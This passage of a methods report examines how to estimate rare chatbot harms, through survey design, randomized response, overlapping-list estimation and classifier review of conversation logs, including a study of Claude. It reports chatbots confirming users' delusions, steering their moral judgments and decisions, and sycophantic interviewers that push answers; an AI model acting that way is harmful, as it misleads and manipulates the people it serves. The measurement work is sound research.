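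However, a form is private only if nobody else sees it. YouGov's poll found that some heavy users of AI tools hide their use from a partner or relative. An invitation with "companion apps" on the envelope could expose the people the survey most needs to reach, so the envelope should mention a broader topic, such as technology at home. Users may also worry that a developer running the survey will link their answers to their account and change or remove a companion they are fond of. A university or statistics office would find it easier to promise that this won't happen.

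Researchers need respondents' written descriptions to weed out mistaken yes answers, but these descriptions are harder to judge without an interviewer to ask what someone meant by "it got weird". One compromise is for an interviewer to recruit people and explain the survey, then hand them a tablet for the sensitive questions.

### Neutral framing

People's answers to identical questions depend on what they think the survey is about. Beals, Carr and colleagues (2017) tested this in *How Does Survey Context Impact Self-reported Fraud Victimization?* by randomly assigning 3,000 American adults to three versions of an online survey, all with the same fraud questions. One was titled "Crime and Fraud in the United States" and began with six questions about crimes such as robbery and assault. Another was described as a survey of consumer buying behavior and began with six questions about shopping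 and sales pitches. The control version mentioned only fraud and went straight to the fraud questions.

*The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization* (Beals, 2014) found that 24% of people given the crime version of the survey reported a fraud in the past year, compared with 27% for the consumer version and 28% for the control. The consumer and control versions did not differ significantly, so the increase in reporting came from leaving out crime rather than from talking about shopping.

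The effect was larger in some groups than the averages suggest. Among people who placed themselves near the top of society, the estimated probability of reporting fraud was 23% in the crime version and 39% in the control. For people aged 65 and over, it was 12% and 22%. The difference was reversed among Black respondents, at 33% in the crime version and 26% in the control. A survey with the wrong title could therefore misstate the differences between groups as well as the total.

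The experiment can't show which version was the most accurate, because nobody knew which respondents had been victims. But it does help interpret the tenfold gap in the survey of college women, which could have come from the introduction as well as the questions. When Beals and colleagues changed only the introduction and the opening questions, reports fell by about a seventh. This suggests, though only weakly because their experiment was about fraud rather than rape, that framing accounts for a small part of such gaps.

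Neutral wording can also count too many people as victims. *Findings from a Pilot Study to Measure Financial Fraud* (DeLiema, Mottola and Deevy, 2017) describes a survey of 2,000 adults from an online panel that avoided the words "fraud", "scam" and "victim". It asked instead about negative financial experiences in which someone had misrepresented or hidden something. Half of the respondents counted as victims within the past year, against 10.8% in an earlier FTC survey, but only 52% of the pilot's victims thought that anyone had intentionally defrauded them. The questionnaire was later heavily reworded and given to a random sample, becoming the government fraud survey that found 1.25%. The pilot's use of an online panel explains some of the drop, but neutral wording clearly needs strict follow-up questions.

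Researchers can also try to make a yes easier to give. Deevy and Beals suggest opening a fraud question by saying that very intelligent people often fall for lottery schemes. A chatbot survey could begin, "Many people find that a chatbot has talked them into something." In the voting survey that inspired this approach, a list of ordinary excuses for not voting reduced the number of people who claimed to have voted. Another idea is to have people first compare words related to honesty. One experiment found that this led students to admit more drinking, but Pashler, Rohrer and Harris (2013) failed to reproduce the effect in *Can the Goal of Honesty Be Primed?*

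### Asking about friends

People may talk more freely about what happened to a friend. Because a victim with many friends appears in many answers, researchers who use the network scale-up method also estimate how many people each respondent knows:

**prevalence = victims known to respondents / all people known to respondents**

Killworth and colleagues (1998), in *Estimation of Seroprevalence, Rape, and Homelessness in the United States*, asked a national sample how many people they knew in each of 32 groups. The sizes of 29 of these groups, such as people with a given first name, were already on record, and the researchers used them to estimate how many people each respondent knew in total. They then estimated that 194,000 women had been raped in the previous 12 months, a figure in the middle of the range from other sources.

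Asking respondents about their acquaintances helps measure rare harms because each respondent can report on many people. If 2,000 respondents know 300 people each, their answers cover 600,000 acquaintances, including 3,000 victims if the prevalence is 0.5%. Many of these acquaintances will overlap, so the survey gives less information than interviewing 600,000 people would. Respondents can also count only the victims they know about. If one victim in ten has told the respondent, the estimate falls from 0.5% to 0.05%.

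Most victims in the US fraud survey had told family or friends, so the correction for fraud would be modest. For companion apps, its size is unknown and could be very large. This method misses victims who tell nobody, the people it was supposed to find, so it makes more sense for harms that relatives can see without being told, such as a delusional breakdown.

### Hiding the answer in a list

In a list experiment, respondents report how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Researchers randomly divide the sample in two. One half sees only harmless statements, such as "I have used a chatbot to plan a meal". The other half sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. If the first half averages 2.00 true statements and the second averages 2.10, about 10% of people have had the sensitive experience.

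The harmless statements make the estimate much less precise. Suppose there are four, each true for half of people and unrelated to the others. With 10,000 respondents, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, four times the 0.5% prevalence to be measured. Choosing better statements reduces the error, but not nearly enough.

Careless counting is just as serious a problem. Ahlquist, Mayer and Jackman (2014), in *Alien Abduction and Voter Impersonation in the 2012 U.S. General Election*, used list experiments to estimate the share of people who had voted under someone else's name and the share who had been abducted by extraterrestrials. The two estimates were nearly identical, which is hard to explain unless people miscounted or didn't read the list.

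### Randomized response

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed a way to make a yes ambiguous. The respondent uses a spinner that the interviewer can't see. With probability p it lands on "This has happened to me", and otherwise on "This has never happened to me". The respondent says only whether the statement is true. If π is the prevalence, the share of people who answer yes is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

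and solving for the prevalence gives

**π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)**

In a survey of 10,000 people with a true prevalence of 0.5% and a p of 0.7, about 35 of the 50 victims get the sensitive statement and say yes. About 2,985 of the 9,950 others get the opposite statement and also say yes. These 3,020 yeses make λ 0.302, and the formula returns 0.002 / 0.4, or 0.5%. A victim who says yes is safely hidden, because only about one yes in a hundred comes from a victim.

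The same crowd of meaningless yeses hides the victims from the researchers. The standard error is

√(λ(1 − λ) / n) / (2p − 1) = √(0.302 × 0.698 / 10,000) / 0.4

or about 1.15 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The estimate could easily come out below zero or above 2%. Matching the precision of the direct question would take about 2.6 million people. Raising p to 0.9 cuts the error to 0.38 points, which is still most of the prevalence.

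Some people won't answer a direct question honestly. If half of the victims deny it, a direct question will give about 0.25%, which is a quarter of a point too low. Randomized response will typically be wrong by more than a whole point, even if everyone answers honestly. It would need about 210,000 respondents to be as accurate as the direct question. Meta's survey of Instagram users was large enough, but few others are.

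These calculations assume that everyone follows the instructions. If 5% of people are confused and answer at random, the estimate in the example rises from 0.5% to about 3%. Random answers to a direct question would inflate the estimate just as much, but fewer people misunderstand a direct question, and researchers can ask those who say yes to describe what happened. They can't do this with randomized response, because the follow-up question would reveal which statement the respondent had seen.

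Early tests of randomized response looked encouraging. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders et al., 2005) combined six studies in which researchers knew the truth about each person. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomized response and 49% with other methods. Such tests have often concentrated on people known to have done what the question asked about, so they can miss false positives, as known-victim checks can.

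Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More Is Not Always Better*, designed a test that could detect both kinds of error. They had 6,505 online participants play dice games in which they could cheat for money, then asked them whether they had cheated. None of the indirect techniques did better overall than a direct question. One of them, the crosswise model, replaces the spinner with a harmless question, such as whether the respondent's mother was born in January or February, and asks only whether the answers to the two questions are the same. More cheats admitted it this way, but more honest players also appeared to confess. Earlier researchers had often assumed that a higher estimate meant more honest answers, and this result shows why that is unsafe, especially when the harm is rare.

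### An AI interviewer

An AI interviewer could combine the privacy of a form with the ability to ask what someone meant. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people answer health questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things than those who believed a person did, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2024) tested interviews led by a large language model on subjects that included political views and people's states of mind. Respondents rated the interviews highly, but that doesn't show they answered truthfully. Neither study checked answers against a record of whether the person had been a victim of anything.

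Having a chatbot ask people about chatbot harm has obvious problems. People who gave up chatbots after a bad experience may refuse to talk to one, while those who are attached to a companion may not want to criticize chatbots to another chatbot. The interviewer can also influence the answers. If a respondent says that an app "sort of pressured" them, a model that tends to agree with people may encourage them to describe this as manipulation. Sympathetic follow-up questions could make things worse for someone who is delusional. And if the developer under study supplies the model, few people will trust the results.

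But some people already tell chatbots things they tell no one else. Researchers could test which method gets the most truthful answers by randomly assigning people with known chat histories to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a plain form. They would have to include users whose chats contain no manipulation, to show how often each method produces a false yes. Until then, it would be safer to use fixed screening questions and let the AI ask only approved follow-ups about missing details, such as when something happened or what the chatbot said.

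### What suits a rare harm

For a national survey of chatbot users, the best choice is probably a form that people fill in alone, with a neutral introduction and direct questions about specific events. This method loses little precision and lets researchers ask people to describe what happened. Randomized response and list experiments suit the opposite case, in which many people have had an experience and most of them hide it.

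That case might exist among heavy users of companion apps. Suppose 20% of them have had a harmful experience and half of those would deny it if asked directly. Researchers could ask 5,000 of them directly and another 5,000 by randomized response. The expected results are 10% and 20%, and the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the concealment would be easy to detect. Researchers should also ask each group, by the same method used for that group's main question, about an app that doesn't exist, to show how much of the difference comes from false yeses. The result would apply only to heavy users and that particular harm, so using it to correct a survey of everyone else would be a guess.

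If most victims never noticed anything wrong, researchers would do more good by spending money on examining conversations than on elaborate ways to keep survey answers private.

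## Estimating unlisted cases from the overlap between lists

Researchers who can't afford a large survey may be able to use existing lists. Some harmed users complain to a regulator, others join a support group, and a few do both. Researchers can use the size of that overlap to estimate how many harmed users did neither. Statisticians call this capture-recapture, because biologists count fish by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish appear in the next. The method is usually called multiple systems estimation when there are three or more lists. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, trace the idea to a 17th-century estimate of London's population, and the dispute over its assumptions goes back nearly two centuries.

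### Two lists

Suppose a chatbot harmed an unknown number of people in one year. A regulator has complaints from 200 of them, a support group has 150 as members, and 10 people are on both lists. So 6.7% of the group's members complained to the regulator. If members were as likely to complain as other victims, the 200 complainants are 6.7% of all victims, and the total is 3,000.

With n1 and n2 for the lengths of the lists and m for the overlap, the reasoning is that m / n2 = n1 / N, which gives

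**N = n1 × n2 / m**

This is the same calculation as dividing the number of complaints by a reporting rate. The rate among the support group's members is 6.7%, so the multiplier is 15. This rate has an advantage over one from old fraud cases because it concerns the same harm and the same regulator.

The simple formula tends to give too high an answer when the overlap is small, and no answer when it is zero. Chapman's version reduces the first problem and avoids the second:

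**N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1**

For lists of 200 and 150 people with 10 in common, the Chapman estimator gives 201 × 151 / 11 − 1, or about 2,760 victims. The two lists contain 340 different people, so about 2,420 victims are on neither.

Chance alone makes this estimate very uncertain. Researchers who found 10 people on both lists could easily have found 5 or 18, so the total could plausibly be from about 1,700 to 6,000. Longer lists would narrow this range, but only if the method's assumptions hold.

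### What can go wrong

The method assumes that both lists draw on the same fixed group of victims, that analysts match people correctly, that being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other, and that every victim has some chance of being listed. The table shows how much the estimate changes when one of the first three assumptions fails and the lists stay the same length.

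| What happens | People found on both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 10 | 2,760 |
| Half the group's members were harmed after the regulator's list closed | 5 | 5,060 |
| Analysts miss four true matches | 6 | 4,330 |
| Analysts make four false matches | 14 | 2,020 |
| The group encourages members to complain, which doubles the overlap | 20 | 1,440 |

Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. This would happen if members of the support group were less likely to complain than other victims, perhaps because the group satisfies their wish to be heard.

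People wrongly included on one list also raise the estimate, because they are unlikely to be on the other. If 40 of the 200 complaints aren't about manipulation and none of those 40 people is in the support group, removing them lowers the estimate from 2,760 to 2,210. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect in the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They compared a complete record of which parts of the proof used which others with a text search whose results were 82% correct. The two-list estimate was 1.22 times the true number. A better search found nearly three times as many of the true links, but 13% of its results were wrong, and the estimate was still 1.14 times the true number. As the researchers point out, this follows from the algebra when one list is complete, so the comparison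 can't show how dependence between lists affects the estimate.

Lists can be dependent even if nobody refers anyone from one to the other, because some victims are easier to find. Suppose that 300 of 3,000 victims suffered severe harm and the other 2,700 had milder cases. Among the severe cases, 40% complain and 30% join the group, compared with about 3% and 2% of the mild cases. The lists again have 200 and 150 names, but about 38 people are now on both, nearly all of them severe cases, and the estimate is only about 780. Analysts could estimate the two groups separately, which in principle gives 300 and 2,700. But they would expect fewer than two mild cases on both lists, and with the simple formula, finding one instead of two would double the estimate of mild cases.

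With two lists, the estimate is always too low if people who are more likely to appear on one list are also more likely to appear on the other. In one of Binette and Steorts's examples, the lists together cover 20% of the population, and the estimate is five ninths of the true total.

The fourth assumption matters most for chatbots. Victims who never notice the harm won't complain or join a support group, so they will appear on neither list unless a relative notices and reports it for them. If nine in ten victims are missed this way, an estimate of 2,760 would cover only a tenth of the 27,600 people harmed. Longer lists and better matching would make the estimate for that tenth more accurate, but wouldn't bring it closer to 27,600.

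### Three or more lists

A third list lets analysts estimate how the lists depend on each other. Suppose clinicians have recorded 100 cases. Of these people, 2 both complained and joined the support group, 12 only complained, 10 only joined the group, and 76 did neither. Because the clinicians' list includes people in all four categories, analysts can use it to measure the association between complaining and joining. The odds ratio, a standard measure of association that equals 1 when there is none, is (2 × 76) / (12 × 10), or about 1.27.

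Among people the clinicians have not seen, 8 are on both remaining lists, 178 only complained and 130 only joined. The number who did neither is unknown. If complaining and joining go together as strongly in this group as among the clinicians' patients, then

(8 × unlisted) / (178 × 130) = 1.27

and about 3,660 people are on no list. Adding the 416 known cases gives a total of about 4,080. The three pairs of lists, taken separately, give 2,760, 1,350 and 1,170. The combined estimate is higher because it allows for the fact that people on one list are more likely to be on another. It is also fragile. If one fewer person had been on all three lists, it would be about 2,250.

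Statisticians usually write this as a log-linear model:

log(expected number of people with a given combination of lists) = constant + a term for each list they are on + a term for each pair of those lists + a term for each set of three + …

The constant is the logarithm of the expected number of people on no list, which is the number analysts want to estimate. With three lists, a full model has eight terms, but only seven of the eight possible combinations of lists can be observed. Analysts therefore have to fix at least one term, and they normally set the term for all three lists together to zero. In the example, this means assuming that the odds ratio of 1.27 applies to both groups.

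Analysts can't test this assumption with the data. If the odds ratio outside the clinics were 2.53, about 7,330 people would be on no list, but the seven visible counts would be the same. Binette and Steorts prove that every method of this kind needs a formula linking the number of people on no list to the visible counts. They quote an earlier paper, which says this link "can neither be learned from data nor tested". With more lists, analysts can estimate more of the other terms, but they still have to assume something about the people on no list.

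Latent class models instead assume that victims fall into a few hidden types, such as easy and hard to find, and that the lists are independent within each type. The example with severe and mild cases makes the same assumption, except that the analyst knew each case's type. When the types are hidden, the analyst needs at least twice as many lists as types, so two types require at least four lists. With fewer lists, different divisions of the population can fit the data equally well and imply different totals. When Binette and Steorts applied one such model to Dutch trafficking data, the calculation kept finding two solutions and did not settle on one. These models also can't detect a type of victim with no chance of appearing on any list.

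### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

The best-known estimate of hidden victims from overlapping lists concerns modern slavery, which includes forced labor and sexual exploitation. In *Modern Slavery*, a paper for the UK's Home Office, Silverman (2014) started with 2,744 potential victims identified in 2013 on five lists, kept by local authorities, charities, the police, other government bodies and people who took reports from the public. Only 221 people were on more than one list. Silverman added terms for pairs of lists to the model one at a time, as long as they improved the fit, and estimated a total of 11,313 victims. The 95% confidence interval, about 10,000 to 13,000, became part of the case for the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

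In the model, there was both positive and negative dependence between lists. People known to local authorities were more likely to be known to charities and the police, perhaps because these bodies refer cases to each other. People reported by the public were less likely to be known to most agencies. Silverman thought this might be because such reports often lacked detail, which would also make them hard to match to other lists. Leaving out the public's list changed the result only slightly.

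Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, objected that Silverman had used the same data to choose the model and to calculate its margin of error. They simulated 10,000 data sets like the real one, with a known number of unlisted victims, and applied the same procedure. The procedure's 95% intervals contained the true number only 39.1% of the time. Including all ten pairs of lists in the model from the start raised this to 94.4%, but widened the interval for the real data to about 6,200–20,800.

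They also objected to leaving out terms for three or more lists. They started with all the two-list and three-list terms, removed the least useful, and estimated 5,552 victims, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485 that doesn't overlap with Silverman's. Their model is better by one standard criterion for choosing between models, but Silverman's is better by another.

Vincent, Bales and colleagues defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020). They argued, among other things, that the simulations should have left out the pairs of lists that Silverman's procedure had found unimportant. The critics replied in *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020) that a method has to work whatever the truth is. They conceded that a newer way of calculating the interval, which repeats the choice of model on resampled data and gave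 a range of 9,300 to 14,300, was more promising than they had expected. But they still saw no justification for ignoring the three-list terms, and said they had not yet seen an intuitive explanation of what that assumption means.

The critics seem right about the interval, but their own figure of 5,552 is no better established than the one they criticize. The two models' estimates are two to four times the number of known victims, which is a useful finding, though much vaguer than "10,000 to 13,000".

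Silverman came to share some of the doubts. In *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery*, Silverman reports that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers. In *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK* (2020), Silverman calls the estimate tentative and probably conservative, and doubts that repeating it would allow a meaningful comparison, partly because the Act itself has probably changed how victims come to be listed. In the same month, the ONS's *Modern slavery in the UK* (2020) concluded that no suitable method existed for counting victims accurately.

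The method has since regained official support. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) recommends it as the cheapest and least biased way to estimate the national total. The review comes from the University of Nottingham, where Silverman was a professor in 2020. It says the Home Office must first stop merging repeated referrals of one person into a single record. Merging erases the overlaps that the method relies on. A chatbot developer would lose the same information by combining a user's own support ticket and a complaint forwarded by a regulator into one record.

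### Tests against known totals

Since nobody knows how many victims of modern slavery there are, Binette and Steorts tested the method on smaller groups whose size they did know. One was the British local authorities' list of 94 people, 40 of whom were also on other lists. They hid the total of 94 and tried to recover it from how those 40 were spread across the other lists. They repeated this with lists from the UK, the Netherlands and Australia, leaving out one list that had no overlap.

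An updated version of Silverman's approach did best on average, with estimates about 16% too low and 95% intervals that contained the true number 90% of the time. A latent class model's estimates were about 40% too low, and its intervals contained the true number 60% of the time. Binette and Steorts call the results highly encouraging, but even the updated approach was typically too high or too low by nearly a factor of two. Everyone in these tests was already known to at least one organization, so the results provide little evidence about people known to none.

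Deaths in war allow the method to be tested on a whole population. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which has used the method in several conflicts, estimated in 2002 that about 10,400 Kosovar Albanian civilians had been killed between March and June 1999. Only about 4,400 deaths were on record. HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation* compares this estimate with a later attempt to document every case, which found about 14,000 deaths and disappearances in 1998 and 1999, most of them in those four months. The later count covers a longer period and includes some soldiers, so the match is approximate, but it supports the claim that more than half the deaths had been missing from the records.

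The method works unusually well for deaths, because a death happens once and usually has a name and a date attached. HRDAG is more doubtful about using it for violence that people survive, which may happen to the same person repeatedly and is reported less often and less consistently. The group thinks the method could at best estimate the number of victims, but not the number of violations. Manipulation by a chatbot has the same problems, and it often has no clear date.

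Epidemiologists use overlapping lists to check how complete disease registers are. A hospital could compare doctors' reports of drug side effects with cases found in patient records. A regulator could match consumer fraud complaints with bank refund claims, although there appears to be no well-known estimate of this kind.

Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many defects their inspectors have missed, and AI evaluators could do the same. If one team of testers finds 60 manipulative patterns in a chatbot, another finds 50, and 20 are the same, there are probably about 150 patterns in total. The two teams would have to work separately, and the true number is likely to be higher because obvious patterns are easy for both to spot. The estimate would help a developer decide whether to keep testing, but it wouldn't show how many users encountered the patterns.

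### Which chatbot lists could work

Harmed users could turn up on at least six kinds of list, and few of these are independent.

| List | Who is likely to be on it | Links with other lists | What identifies people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator complaints | People who blame the chatbot and find the regulator | Lawyers and support groups may suggest complaining | Names and email addresses, usually missing from public copies |
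| Developer support tickets | Customers who want a refund or a fix | A user who gets help may not go to a regulator | Account details |
| Lawsuits | Severe cases that a lawyer will take | Journalists report many of them | Usually real names, but often not for children |
| Clinicians' cases | People ill enough to seek care | Clinicians may recommend a support group | Confidential medical records |
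| Support groups | People who want to talk about what happened | Members advise each other on complaining and suing | Often just a screen name |
| News databases | People whose cases interest a journalist | Many entries repeat lawsuits | Names in some stories, none in others |

Regulator complaints and support tickets are probably the most practical pair, since both usually include an email address that analysts can use to match people. People on one list could be more or less likely to appear on the other. Persistent people may write to both, while those who get a quick refund from support may never complain to the regulator. A third list would help analysts estimate this dependence. Clinicians could provide an especially useful one by asking every new patient about chatbot use, because it could include patients who don't blame the chatbot themselves, though it would still miss people who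 never seek care.

Researchers can also create a list that is independent of the others by design. After the 2011 UK census, officials ran a follow-up survey and estimated how many people the census had missed by checking how many survey respondents it had counted. A random survey of chatbot users could provide a similar list, because complaining to a regulator wouldn't affect anyone's chance of being chosen. But if 0.5% of users were harmed, finding 150 victims would take 30,000 respondents, and the survey would miss victims who didn't notice the harm or kept it secret.

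News databases are the easiest lists to obtain but the least suitable, because when the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both include a case, their entries usually come from the same news story. Suppose journalists cover 30 out of 3,000 victims. One database includes 20 of these cases, the other includes 15, and 10 are in both. The simple formula gives 20 × 15 / 10, or 30, which is the correct number of cases in the news but underestimates the number of victims by a factor of 100.

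Database entries also don't correspond one-to-one with the people harmed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that one system can harm many people in nearly the same way, and that the database's editors proposed cataloging such repeats as "variants" of a known incident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three public repositories, warns of the opposite problem, that the repositories may record related events separately.

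A news database could still serve as one list if the other came from a source other than news. For self-driving cars, the second list could be the collision reports that companies must file for every crash during testing in California. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly totals from those reports with the AI Incident Database and found a correlation of only 0.12. This suggests that news is a poor way to follow trends, but it doesn't establish that the lists are independent. To establish that, researchers would have to check whether particular crashes appear in both.

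### Matching people who want to stay anonymous

Matching is hardest when people have the most reason to hide their names. A support group may know a member only by a screen name, and a regulator may release complaints with the names removed. Analysts could match on other details, such as age, home state, app and month of the incident. But 200 complaints and 150 members make 30,000 possible pairs. If one in 3,000 pairs of unrelated people has matching details, there will be about 10 false matches, as many as the true ones. The overlap would double to 20, and the estimate would fall to 1,440.

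The organizations that hold the real identifiers can compare them without showing them to each other. Each converts its email addresses into codes using the same secret key, then sends the codes to a third party that doesn't have the key. The same address always produces the same code, so the third party can count the matches and return only the totals. If the codes were made without a key, anyone with a list of email addresses could generate them and look people up. Private set intersection, a family of cryptographic protocols, can let two organizations count the people on both lists without a third party. A two-list estimate needs only that count from the comparison.

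Such methods protect people's identities but don't correct the records. Someone who complains from a work email address and joins a support group under a throwaway one will still be counted as two people. Organizations could also compare phone numbers or dates of birth, but many support groups don't collect them and probably shouldn't. Very small overlaps may also need protection, since an overlap of one could confirm a suspicion about a particular person.

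A simpler option is to ask the members of the support group, anonymously, whether they complained to the regulator. This gives the overlap without matching any names. But people may say they complained when they didn't, or may have complained to a different body. If 10 members really complained and another 5 wrongly said they had, the estimate would fall from 2,760 to about 1,900. Asking for the month of the complaint and whether they received a reference number would help catch some of these mistakes.

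### When the estimate is a safe minimum

A regulator may not need the exact number of victims. Knowing that there are at least 1,000 could be enough to justify an investigation. Overlapping lists can sometimes show this, because several sources of error make the estimate too low. The estimate leaves out people who noticed nothing and so appear on neither list. It is also too low when the same victims are easier to find for both lists, or when one list refers people to the other.

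Other errors push the estimate up. Before calling it a minimum, analysts should check that each person was harmed in the right period, remove complaints about other matters, and count doubtful matches as real. In the example, counting all 18 matches, 10 certain and 8 doubtful, gives an estimate of about 1,600 victims. Allowing for chance lowers the minimum to about 1,100, still more than three times the number of people on the lists.

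This reasoning fails if being on one list makes people less likely to be on the other. That could happen if lawyers tell clients not to post in support groups, or if a developer gives refunds only to people who promise not to complain. With two lists, the counts can't reveal this problem, so analysts have to rule it out from what they know about how people get on each list. Adding more lists helps to detect it, but the simple guarantee no longer holds. Binette and Steorts show that with three or more lists, differences between people can make the estimate too low or too high. Chao's estimator, an alternative that HRDAG mentions, gives a lower bound when people differ in how easy they are to find, but it doesn't model dependence between the lists.

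If analysts can't rule out negative dependence or match people reliably, the safest minimum is the number of verified victims on the longest list. If that list is the regulator's 200 complaints, the minimum is at most 200 people. To include users who didn't notice the manipulation, researchers need a list that doesn't depend on anyone coming forward, such as accounts that a classifier has flagged in the developer's conversation logs.

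## Measuring manipulation in conversation logs

A developer's conversation logs include manipulative replies that users did not notice. But such replies are rare, the logs contain many millions of conversations, and privacy rules keep staff from reading most of them. Models therefore have to classify nearly all the conversations, and the estimate depends on how often the models are wrong.

### From a week of conversations to a rate

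Sharma and colleagues, for example, began their study of Claude with a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from the consumer version, all from the week of December 12 to 19, 2025.

A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then screened the sample. It discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as coding requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample, for a larger model to examine.

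The larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these for three kinds of potential harm. Reality distortion means that Claude could leave the user with false beliefs. Value judgment distortion means that the user hands moral judgments over to Claude, and action distortion means that the user hands over personal decisions, such as what to text a partner. Guidelines defined four levels, from none to severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild reality distortion, and agreeing that the government is plotting against the user is severe. When the model rated the potential as moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user writing "I regretted it instantly" after sending a message that Claude had drafted.

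To check the ratings, a person labeled a small set of conversations that users had shared with Anthropic by clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

Finally, Opus wrote a short description of the behavior in each relevant conversation, software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group without quoting anyone. The researchers could then see what the ratings had picked up without reading private transcripts. The summaries also revealed mistakes. Opus had marked 539 conversations as showing users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but in the second most common pattern among these, the users gave the orders and wanted Claude to call them "Master".

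### What the Claude study found

The rates below combine figures from the paper and from Anthropic's own summary of it.

| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.48% (7,200 conversations) | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | 0.05% (1 in 2,100) | 0.53% (7,883 conversations) | None found |
| Action | 0.02% (1 in 6,000) | 0.88% (13,172 conversations) | 0.018% |

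About 10% of conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion showed signs that the distortion had happened. For action distortion, the share was about 2%.

None of these figures is a rate of manipulation. In one group of conversations with moderate action distortion, users had Claude write entire news articles, which may be bad for readers but doesn't manipulate the user. Anthropic stresses that users in these conversations "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for the verdicts and scripts they get. That argument is weaker when Claude confirms a delusion, because a person who asks whether they are being stalked wants to know the truth. To estimate the rate of manipulation, an analyst would have to review the groups and decide which ones count as manipulation.

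The rates vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which made up about 40% of conversations, the share was close to zero. The overall rate depends heavily on what people use the chatbot for. If software fell from 40% to 20% of Claude's conversations and the mix of other topics stayed the same, the overall rate would rise by about a third without any change in Claude's behavior. A companion app, where almost every conversation is personal, could have a far higher rate than Claude even if its replies were no worse.

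In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three types. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgment, but it was still above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. A developer that looked for manipulation among its thumbs-down ratings would therefore miss many of the users whose delusions its chatbot had confirmed.

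The rated conversations also suggest that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues used rated conversations because Anthropic deletes ordinary ones too soon to study a whole year. They can't say what caused the increase. As models improve, fewer people may click thumbs down over simple failures such as broken code, so personal conversations would make up more of the sample even if they had not become more common.

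### Why the figures for actual harm may be too low

The researchers count a case as actual harm only if the user reveals it in the same conversation, so they miss any regret that comes later. People can also act on a false belief without learning that it is false, and most of the users who showed signs of actual reality distortion still held the belief. For value judgments, the researchers found no cases of actual harm among 7,883 candidates, but their method required users to recognize the harm and say so. For these reasons, they call their figures a likely lower bound.

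This reasoning accounts for missed cases but not for false alarms. The researchers tuned the prompts for detecting actual harm on only a handful of real examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many spurious detections, but they don't report how many of the roughly 720 conversations flagged for actual reality distortion were confirmed by a person. Some users who told Claude "you've opened my eyes" may have already believed the same thing for years. The true rate is probably higher because so much happens after a conversation ends, but the data don't prove this.

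### Is the validation good enough to correct the rate?

In the validation test, one person gave 50 conversations seven ratings each, for a total of 350. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The test shows that Opus could broadly apply the guidelines, but it isn't enough to correct the figure of 0.076%.

Agreement within one level is too loose a standard for a rate that includes only the top level, because a moderate case rated as severe still counts as agreement. Moderate reality distortion is more than five times as common as severe, so if Opus rated a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the 0.076%.

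The sample was also too small to measure false alarms. Opus rated about 1,140 of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe for reality distortion. If it wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in 200, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A test on 50 conversations can't measure an error rate that low, because even a perfect score would be compatible with a rate of up to about 6%. The paper's margins of error don't account for such mistakes, because they reflect only chance in which conversations the researchers sampled. The margin for actual reality distortion, 0.045% to 0.052%, was calculated as if every rating was right.

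The cases lost in screening look easier to correct for. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screen discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on any measure. If it lost the same share of severe reality distortion, the true rate would be 0.076% / 0.88, or 0.086%. But users had rated these conversations, and the screen let through 22% of them, compared with 7% of ordinary conversations, so it could lose a different share in ordinary traffic. It also tended to lose fewer severe cases than mild ones. Because the test compared the screen with Opus rather than with people, it couldn't detect cases that both models missed, and some of the "lost" cases may have been false alarms by Opus.

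Sharma and colleagues say that their method doesn't give high-precision estimates. The 0.076% figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the true rate could well be half or twice that.

To validate a classifier better, researchers would need to read more conversations, and users would have to allow it. In an earlier study of advice and coaching conversations, Anthropic also limited its human checks to conversations that users had chosen to share. People who click a feedback button may differ from those who don't, so a classifier that is accurate on their conversations could be less accurate on the rest.

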